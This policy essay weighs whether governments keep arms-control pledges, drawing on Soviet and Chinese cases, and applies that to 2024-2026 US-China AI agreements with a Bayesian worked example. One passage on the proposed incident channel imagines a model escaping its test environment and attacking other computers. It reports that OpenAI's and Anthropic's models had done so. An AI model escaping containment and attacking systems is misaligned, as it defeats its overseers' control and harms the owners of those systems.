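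Moscow had wanted a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted one on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

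A government willing to cheat could sign the convention and give up almost nothing, though complying meant a real sacrifice for any government that wanted biological weapons. A laboratory that grows anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one that grows it for a bomb. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons.

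Americans had one good chance to notice the Soviet biological weapons program. In the spring of 1979, more than 60 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which had a military microbiology facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to renounce biological weapons, considered the meat story plausible throughout the 1980s. He had reason for doubt, because some of the government's evidence against Moscow was bad. In 1981 the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of supplying a toxic "yellow rain" to their allies in Southeast Asia, but Meselson and others made a strong case that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

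The truth came out through defectors and the Soviet collapse. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States the same year and described a programme that had employed tens of thousands of people. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk and reported in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility.

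This is one of the clearest historical cases of hiding, and it matches the scenario in the worked example where the pledge is deep and monitoring is weak.

Moscow may have believed the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, has argued that American double agents fed the Soviets false reports of secret American weapons work, which may have encouraged them to continue their own. A government that breaks a limit because it thinks the other side already has isn't insincere in the sense used here. But the Soviet programme began so soon after signing, and became so large, that deliberate cheating still seems the better explanation.

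### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985 to 1989

In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. American officials noted that the Soviets had just completed their planned tests, much as they had before their 1958 halt, which made the gesture easy to dismiss. Gorbachev extended the halt several times before resuming tests in early 1987.

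His later moves required far more. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he signed with President Ronald Reagan in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side sent inspectors to count the other's missiles and watch it destroy them. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

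At the United Nations in December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, whatever the West did. He promised to take 10,000 tanks out of Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union and to disband six of the tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. NATO feared those divisions most, and Western satellites could see whether they left. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev stepped down as chief of the Soviet general staff the same week. Soviet spokesmen cited his health, but many Westerners took his departure as a sign that the cuts hurt.

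American officials changed their minds at very different speeds:

- George Shultz, the secretary of state, was among the earliest, and by 1987 he was telling colleagues that Gorbachev was a new kind of Soviet leader.
- Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983. Asked about it in Moscow in May 1988, he said that he had been talking about another era.
- Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, warned Reagan in November 1987, two weeks before the INF signing, that Gorbachev wanted a breathing space in which to rebuild Soviet power.
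- Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, said on television in January 1989, six weeks after the UN speech, that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev was probably trying to make trouble within the Western alliance.
- Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, predicted in April 1989 that Gorbachev would fail and that someone more hostile would replace him.

Bush reviewed Soviet policy for his first months in office before declaring in May 1989 that he wanted to move beyond containment. Most of the sceptics in his administration changed their minds later, after Moscow let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall that autumn and accepted a united Germany in NATO in 1990. Some officials therefore took three years longer than others to reach the same conclusion, although they all had access to the same intelligence. Kydd's model doesn't allow for this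 delay, because in it a large enough sacrifice reveals at once whether a state is trustworthy.

The sceptics had reason to doubt Gorbachev. An insincere government that planned to wait would have wanted Gates's breathing space, and Cheney was partly right, since hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. But the tank divisions left, and the missiles were gone by the deadline. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Gorbachev's sincerity turned out to be a poor guide to how Russian governments would act a quarter of a century later.

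While American inspectors were counting missiles at Votkinsk, Gorbachev's government was also running a biological weapons programme, in which Biopreparat's scientists were developing strains of plague and anthrax. The same leadership kept an arms control promise that inspectors could check and broke one that they couldn't, so it is risky to assume that a government that is sincere about one pledge will be sincere about another.

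### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial gain. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying for national security. The United States maintained that it didn't steal secrets for its companies, so it gave up nothing. American officials said China had been doing so on a large scale, so the agreement required much more of Beijing.

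The Obama administration had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014, and in the weeks before Xi's visit it signaled that it was preparing sanctions. By agreeing, Xi avoided embarrassment at the summit and probably the sanctions too. Those were the benefits Beijing stood to gain, rather than American restraint, and an insincere government would have wanted them as much as a sincere one.

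Much of the evidence on whether China complied came from companies that sell protection against hackers. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Over nearly three and a half years, it identified 262 network break-ins by these groups, 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. Reuters, in Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), reported that the number of break-ins had fallen 90 per cent in two years and that China appeared to be abiding by its pledge. Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) reports that these groups carried out no more than ten attacks a month in 2016.

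But the decline in intrusions began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's trip, and somebody may have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. The company concluded that the agreement was one point in a series of changes that had been under way for years. Similarly, Von Stein found that countries that accepted the IMF's rule on payments had started behaving like signatories well before they signed.

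The decline has several other explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their scattered hacking units under central control. His campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state equipment for private business. Security companies had been publishing the names and methods of Chinese groups since 2013, and the 2014 indictments showed that Washington was prepared to go further. FireEye thinks all of these contributed but can't say how much each one did.

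Some of the hackers turned to other countries. NDTV cites a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab who had seen a flurry of new spying on Russian government agencies and technology firms, and on targets in India, Japan and South Korea. Others probably got better at avoiding notice. Recorded Future (2023), another security company, describes Chinese state hackers putting more effort into hiding their tracks, partly because of the military restructuring and partly because of public exposure. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, mostly on its customers' networks, so a group that learned to hide would have appeared to have stopped.

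The intrusions also continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group spent months inside an American technology company collecting data on navigation software. The software has military and commercial uses, so this could have been forbidden theft or permitted spying, depending on who received the files. FireEye also doubted that Beijing controlled all 72 groups it studied to the same degree, since they included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, so Xi could have meant what he said and still failed to stop some of them.

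Over the next few years American officials hardened their view. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking companies including Siemens and Moody's Analytics, and said the hacking had continued until that May. A year later Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but that the number of attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015. In December 2018 the department charged two more Chinese hackers over a campaign to steal business secrets from dozens of companies, which officials called a violation of Xi's promise.

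By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had much less goodwill left to protect. It may have planned from the start to hold back only until the threat of sanctions passed. Or it may have meant to keep the promise and then lost interest as relations soured, or never managed to enforce it fully. A fall in intrusions was good for American companies in any of these cases, but it was a poor guide to what would happen next.

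### China's halt to nuclear testing, 1996 to 2026

China was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to stop testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists 45 Chinese tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. The Americans had stopped in 1992. China conducted about two tests a year until it declared a moratorium in July 1996, according to the Wisconsin Project (1999), an American group that tracks the spread of weapons. That September it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size.

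China had run few nuclear tests, so it had less data for checking its computer simulations than a country that had run a thousand, and a test ban ought to have hurt it more. Arnett, writing for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, calls China's acceptance of the treaty a watershed in its arms control policy. But he also thinks that modernising missiles and other delivery systems had by then become more important than modernising warheads, which would make the ban a smaller sacrifice.

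China had also timed its halt well, since its pledge came into effect just as it got most of what it had been testing for. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that during the negotiations China wanted to go on testing and to prevent any treaty before 1996. Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, summarises what the last tests achieved, drawing on a history of the Chinese programme by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang. In 1992 China tested a 210-kilogram warhead with a yield of 425 kilotons. By 1996 it had developed a 95-kilogram one that yielded 95 kilotons, small enough for a single missile to carry many of them. A Chinese weapons designer called one of the 1996 tests "a great spanning leap".

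China's own account is more flattering. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford report by Zou Yunhua, who served on the Chinese delegation, says that China suspended testing partly to increase confidence that it would sign, and that it wanted a peaceful world in which to develop its economy. China agreed to sign although it wasn't entirely satisfied with the text, and in the final stage it resisted what it saw as potential abuses of on-site inspection. A commentator in The Japan Times (1999) suspected a hidden motive, guessing that China had foreseen a technical breakthrough that would let it do without tests. He or she also recalled a report that the American defence secretary had offered Beijing computer simulation technology in return for its signature.

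The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999. Two weeks later Sha Zukang, a senior Chinese arms control official, said that Chinese ratification was "only a matter of time" and that American approval would help, The Independent reported. Twenty-seven years later neither country has ratified the treaty, which can't enter into force without them.

The treaty's strongest checks, including on-site inspections, begin only once it is in force. Its organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of seismic stations and other sensors that can detect a nuclear explosion equal to about 500 tons of TNT or more. Detection is better around old test sites, where seismologists can compare a new tremor with records of past explosions.

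The first public American suspicions concerned events well below that size. In 2019 the State Department wrote that China had "probably carried out" several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but it did not accuse China of breaking the treaty. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, went further on February 6, 2026, when he told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He alleged that China had hidden its explosions by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock.

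Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 from around Lop Nur, China's main test site. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. He estimated the yield at about 10 tons if China had not tried to muffle it. The US National Academy of Sciences reported in 2012 that muffling an explosion in hard rock like Lop Nur's, known as decoupling, could shrink its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If China did muffle the explosion that well, the true yield would have been 200 to 400 tons.

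Nobody outside the American government has confirmed its charge that China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020, and PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) notes that no other government or intelligence service has backed it. The test-ban treaty organisation's stations detected two very small events, twelve seconds apart, but its head said that they were far too weak for anyone to be confident of the cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge, because either an explosion or an earthquake could have produced the signal and only one good station had recorded it. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reached no conclusion from satellite pictures.

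There are reasons to suspect both governments. According to Newsday, Yeaw said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its own site in Nevada. A government with something to hide would do that, but a merely secretive one might too. China's Foreign Ministry called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. President Trump had ordered new American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries just over three months before DiNanno spoke, and DiNanno mentioned the order immediately before making his accusation. Schneider, who treats secret Chinese testing as a fact, has long argued for resuming American tests.

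Even if the charge is true, how much it matters depends on the tests' yield, which nobody has established. The Academy's report suggested that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while tests of 100 to 1,000 tons could help a country improve its main designs. Brandon Williams, who heads the American nuclear weapons agency, has said China's tests are in the hundreds of tons.

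The United States and China have held quiet talks about the growing Chinese arsenal and American doubts that China is keeping to the test ban, according to a September Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On September 30 the United States set off conventional explosives underground in an experiment meant to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, The Straits Times reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). A week later CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN story that the two sides had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, and that China had raised the idea first.

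The proposal is mildly reassuring, because a Chinese government that had been cheating would presumably be less keen on visitors. But an inspector in a laboratory hundreds of kilometres from Lop Nur would learn little about what happened there in 2020. If China invited American seismologists to set up instruments near the test site, which Yeaw says it has refused to do, that would be much harder to explain as a bluff.

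### Depth and observability compared

| Pledge | What it asked of Moscow or Beijing | What outsiders could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Little at first, more each year | Large explosions, but not preparations | Moscow kept it for almost three years, then openly dropped it |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | An entire class of weapons | Almost nothing | Moscow cheated in secret for about twenty years |
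| INF Treaty and troop cuts, 1987–88 | 1,846 missiles, 500,000 troops | Nearly everything | Moscow did what it had promised |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | An end to theft for companies, but not to spying | Intrusions that security firms happened to find | Intrusions fell, beginning before the deal, and American officials later alleged violations |
| Nuclear tests, 1996 | New warhead designs, after China had finished several | Explosions above about 500 tons, and some smaller ones | China has set off no large explosion since, and the United States alleges a small one |

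The INF Treaty and the troop cuts are the only pledges here that were both deep and easy to check, and they did the most to change American minds. That fits the worked example, in which only a deep pledge with strong monitoring separates a sincere rival from an insincere one. The biological weapons convention was also deep but was hard to check, and Soviet acceptance of it was no evidence of sincerity. The test moratorium was shallow when it began, so keeping it was only weak evidence.

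Any country that cheated did so where monitors couldn't see it. Moscow hid laboratories, but it didn't hide nuclear explosions in 1959, when it would have risked getting caught. If China has broken the test ban, it has done so at yields too low for the worldwide monitoring network to detect reliably.

Monitors also can't detect a change of plan. As far as anyone can tell, the Soviets kept the moratorium until they decided to resume testing. Inspectors at every Soviet test site in 1960 would have reported no tests, but an American president would have been wrong to conclude that the Soviets would continue to hold back.

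Five cases are too few to show how often governments keep such promises. These five probably also make cheating look more common than it is, because people write much more about betrayals and breakthroughs than about pledges that everybody quietly keeps. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and neither has tested there since. Including that treaty would make the record look more reassuring, but it is weaker evidence of sincerity because compliance was easy to check and both sides could still test underground.

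For pledges that nobody can check, the bias may run the other way. The world learned about Biopreparat because two of its senior scientists defected and the Soviet state fell apart. China's archives are closed, and a list of cases can't include a programme that is still secret. Hindsight also makes Gorbachev look easier to read than he was. He made his concessions while changing almost everything about his country, so it is hard to tell how much the inspections and missile counts would have persuaded anyone by themselves.

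The gains from cheating were also fairly small in all five cases. A successful cheater could have won some better warheads, a germ weapon it might never use, or another company's blueprints. If Patell and Guest are right that the winner of an AI race could gain a decisive advantage, a government would have much more reason to match a pledge and wait than Khrushchev had.

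## What have the US–China statements on AI shown so far?

American and Chinese leaders have made announcements about AI at four of their meetings since late 2024. None of the announcements limits how either country develops the technology, so they are weaker evidence of Beijing's intentions than the 2015 promise on hacking. They show what Beijing will agree to when it has to give up little, and how differently two governments can describe the same agreement.

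### Lima, November 2024

Xi gave up almost nothing by agreeing with Biden that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear power had announced plans to hand that decision to software, and the Chinese Communist Party, which is careful to keep control of its army, would probably be among the last to try. American officials had publicly asked China and Russia for such a statement that May. But China broke off nuclear arms talks in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so agreeing to any statement about nuclear weapons was still a small diplomatic concession.

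Nobody outside China could check whether Beijing kept its promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans. An inspector would need access to China's nuclear command system, and even then would struggle to detect an officer who approves whatever the software recommends. Making the promise conditional would also have had little point, because a country gains nothing by handing launch decisions to a machine when the other side breaks its promise.

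### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. A few days later, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole and finds that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", which fairly describes most of what the two countries have since agreed about AI.

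Agreeing to talk takes up only some officials' time, but anyone can check whether the talks happen, and these took four months to happen. On September 24, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first under Trump, as Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts about AI in Geneva in 2024. Holding the dialogue inside trade talks makes Beijing's participation harder to interpret, because being helpful on AI might earn it something on tariffs.

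### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

Less than two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, Amodei published the essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He argued that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China. But he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports Beijing's response.

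The essay came out on a Saturday. On Sunday, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI, wins." The same day, the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On Monday, Guo was asked about the essay and said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together.

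Guo's reply wasn't necessarily a refusal to slow down, because the reporter had asked about an essay that combined a slowdown with chip controls, and Guo's answer doesn't show which part he objected to. A few days earlier, American agencies including the FBI had accused Chinese AI developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models, and China's Commerce Ministry had called the accusation groundless. An essay by an American chief executive about the danger of a Chinese lead was unlikely to get a friendly answer that week, whatever Chinese leaders thought about AI risk.

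Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's problem by asking, if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei could partly answer her with the worked example, in which keeping the chip controls makes the offer less tempting to a government that plans to cheat. But a sincere Beijing might see only a proposal to keep China in second place.

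Beijing had no offer to accept, because Amodei doesn't speak for the American government and the president had rejected the idea a day before Guo spoke.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington at the end of September produced a second agreement on AI, which each government announced in its own words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. In the American version, the two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November. In the Chinese version, they agreed on establishing an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November. Both versions include a channel for communicating about incidents.

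"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI". Although this may be only a matter of taste, most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An American official who wanted to avoid reporting something could therefore argue that an ordinary model's misbehaviour wasn't an "SI incident", an argument the Chinese wording doesn't allow.

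The channel would have a downside for Beijing only when it had bad news to send. Suppose a Chinese company's model broke out of its test environment and attacked other computers, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done. Reporting this to Washington would embarrass the company and reveal something about how capable its model was. An insincere government would be tempted to keep quiet, and American officials wouldn't know about the incident unless they found out some other way.

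A prompt report that embarrassed Beijing would be better evidence of its sincerity than the agreement itself. The published texts don't make either country's reports conditional on the other's, but each country would probably stop reporting if the other stopped.

The agreement also leaves out the terms that would show when a government had broken it. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

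The most specific Chinese ideas for filling these gaps came from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss concrete questions in November. The article suggests agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also suggests rules on which incidents countries must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if they don't.

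If Beijing were only pretending, it would benefit from vague terms and have little reason to let a state-linked outlet ask for deadlines and penalties. But an article isn't a negotiating position. Reporting rules would also bind the Americans more tightly than the Chinese for now, because American companies have the most capable models and have already had serious incidents.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

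When Trump arrived in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit in November, Xi met him at the airport, which he hadn't done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and an hour-long meeting the next day. The welcome was a real gesture, but it was about the relationship in general rather than AI. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips again.

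People who took part in the meeting, or spoke for those who did, gave noticeably different accounts of what it achieved on AI:

- Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have at least some minimum guardrails. He added that they hadn't gone into what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
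- Bessent said that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip.
- China's Foreign Ministry said that Xi had called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control. Its account doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

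These accounts don't contradict each other, but only Bessent's includes a promise that a government could break. Even that promise is unlikely to make either side give up much, because it doesn't restrict competition. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and argued in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

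Keeping the promise could become a greater military disadvantage if armies came to depend on software that chooses targets faster than any officer can follow, because a country that kept a person in charge of each major attack would be slower than one that didn't. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a person was really in charge, since a soldier who presses a button when told to looks much the same as one who thinks first. Bessent didn't describe the promise as conditional, but a government would have a strong reason to drop it if it thought the other side's weapons were running on their own.

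Xi and Trump also took opposite positions in public. Xi urged joint safety work, while Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

Xi gave up very little by taking this position, though a sincere leader in his place might have said the same things. He had made much the same case at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. He didn't name a model that Chinese companies would stop training or a date by which they would stop. Because Trump had ruled out global rules, Xi could call for cooperation with little risk that Washington would respond with a demanding proposal.

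Trump's position was consistent with what he had said in September, so it did him little harm at home, at least among supporters who want the United States to win the AI race. Abroad, it let Xi appear the more responsible of the two. Anyone who later tried to negotiate a limit on AI would also find it harder to make an American offer believable, because Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether a president who objects to rules on AI would hold American companies to one.

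### The November round and the Miami meeting

Very little public information appeared about the dialogue that both governments had promised for November. On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department responsible, Wallstreetcn reported.

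A month later, Bessent said in a New York speech that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side committed to slowing AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Gilad Abiri still described the next round as set for November in a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin. Neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the round, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. If the round was postponed, that would be weak evidence of bad faith by either side. Governments often postpone meetings, and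 the trade truce and the dispute over Nvidia were taking up much of the same officials' attention. But when a government is slow to keep a promise that requires no sacrifice, observers have little reason to expect it to keep one that does.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne lists only tariff business for that meeting. The leaders would have to settle the planned tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side and decide what happens to the trade truce, which runs out on January 10. An AI limit could still come up, but Beijing would be considering it alongside a tariff deadline, which would make its agreement harder to interpret.

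### Who believes Beijing

Few commentators on these statements ask directly whether Beijing would keep a limit. Most are judging whether China wants stable relations with the United States or whether its leaders worry about AI, so their arguments apply only indirectly to whether it would keep one.

Chinese analysts tend to give the favourable reading. After the May summit, an analysis from the centre for AI governance at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and argued that the summit had helped make dialogue on AI more practical. In September, Wang Zichen of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the emphasis on regular meetings between officials suggested an effort to make stability more durable. This is partly persuasive, because a channel that officials use every month is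 harder to drop than a summit statement. But analysts in Beijing and Shanghai would find it awkward to call their own government insincere in public, so their favourable readings add little evidence that it is sincere.

Chinese officials' remarks about their own country's problems are stronger evidence that China is sincere. ABC News notes that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. A security chief has less reason than a diplomat to please Americans. Those risks may mostly mean espionage and dissent, though, and a government could worry about both and still want to train the largest models it can. The Center for American Progress argues that the party would protect itself from a rogue AI out of self-interest, and this remains the best reason to think Beijing might really want a limit.

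Those who read Beijing's statements as tactical point to its other goals at the time. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, judges that Xi's message in May was meant to extend the trade truce and buy "more time and strategic space for China". Beijing was also trying to head off new tariffs and export controls. This analysis concerns the whole summit, not AI in particular, but it is consistent with a government feigning cooperation to gain time. American officials can add that China's 2015 promise on commercial hacking weakened once relations worsened, and that Chinese companies are now copying American models.

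China's preference for governing AI through the United Nations is consistent with both sincerity and insincerity. In late September, Guo said that China was willing to continue the AI dialogue with Washington but that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A government that wanted to avoid a binding limit would prefer the UN because it is large and slow, but a sincere government would also prefer it if it expected American allies to outvote it anywhere else.

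Chinese state media and commentators have also been suspicious of American motives. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that they thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead, after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries. They expected the United States to impose more controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced, and it had done so by mid-November.

### What China's own AI rules add

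China has regulated its AI companies more heavily than the United States has, and did so without asking for anything in return. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment first and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should check samples of their training data by hand and test the model with at least 2,000 questions, including some it should refuse to answer.

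These rules have delayed Chinese companies as well as costing them money. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after regulators had approved it. By then ChatGPT had been gaining users elsewhere for nine months. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence that Beijing will hold back its own AI industry when it sees a reason to. As in the worked example, the evidence is stronger because Beijing got no American restraint in exchange.

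But the 2024 standard's list of 31 risks for companies to guard against begins with content that might undermine the state or the party's values. A government that cared only about staying in power would write such rules, and it could still plan to break an AI limit as soon as doing so helped it. The 2023 rules also exempt research and any system that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A company could therefore train a model of any size for its own use without triggering them, and a secret programme would be entirely exempt.

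China's AI rules are better evidence of what Beijing can do than of what it wants. Regulators already know which companies offer large models, and those companies obey them. If Beijing accepted a cap on training and a well-known company then broke it, Chinese officials couldn't easily claim to have lost control, as they could with some of the hackers in 2015. But the same control would also make a secret project easier to hide. If the regulator began requiring companies to register large training runs in advance, before any pledge was in place, that would be much better evidence of Beijing's intentions than another chatbot rule. It would restrict the activity that an AI pledge would cover, and it would be expensive to set up for show.

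### No matched limit yet

Neither government has offered the other a conditional limit that would require much change in behavior, so Beijing hasn't had one to match. Under the Lima statement and the Shenzhen military accord, each side is to avoid something it had no announced plan to do. The May and September agreements are about holding talks. No Chinese company is known to have cancelled a training run or delayed publishing a model because of any of these statements or agreements.

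Abiri suggests in Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel only helps once something has gone wrong. That would be a deeper commitment, since companies in both countries would have to delay some releases. He thinks an idea that has become American policy stands in the way, and Trump's refusal in Shenzhen to accept global rules suggests that Abiri is right.

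Xi could make the first offer, for example that China would halt training runs above a stated size if the United States did. He hasn't done so, and while Trump seems certain to refuse, such an offer would carry almost as little risk for Xi as a speech. It would start to give Americans evidence of China's sincerity only if Xi made it to a president who might accept.

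## How far should an observer's belief move when Beijing matches?

Suppose an American official who gives China three chances in ten of being sincere hears that Beijing has matched a pledge. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from an eighteenth-century English clergyman, tells the official how far to move. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A belief of 0.30 is the same as odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. The rule is then one multiplication:

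odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the news is if the government is sincere as if it is insincere. The observer's belief, expressed as a probability, is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Some pledges demand little, such as a high ceiling that no Chinese company was about to reach. If 95 per cent of sincere governments and 85 per cent of insincere ones would match such a pledge, the likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 85, or about 1.12. A match would then raise the odds that Beijing is sincere from 0.43 to 0.48, and an observer's belief that it is sincere from 0.30 to about 0.32. The 95 and 85 per cent figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

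If 300 of 1,000 governments like the one in Beijing were sincere, 285 of them would match the easy pledge, and so would 595 of the 700 insincere ones. Sincere governments would then account for 285 of the 880 matches, or 32 per cent.

The other 120 governments refuse, and only 15 of those are sincere, so a refusal should lower the official's belief to about 0.13. A refusal moves the belief much further than a match because it is much less expected. But the 0.13 figure depends heavily on the guess that only one sincere government in twenty would turn the pledge down. If distrust of Washington led sincere governments to refuse as often as insincere ones, a refusal would leave the belief at 0.30.

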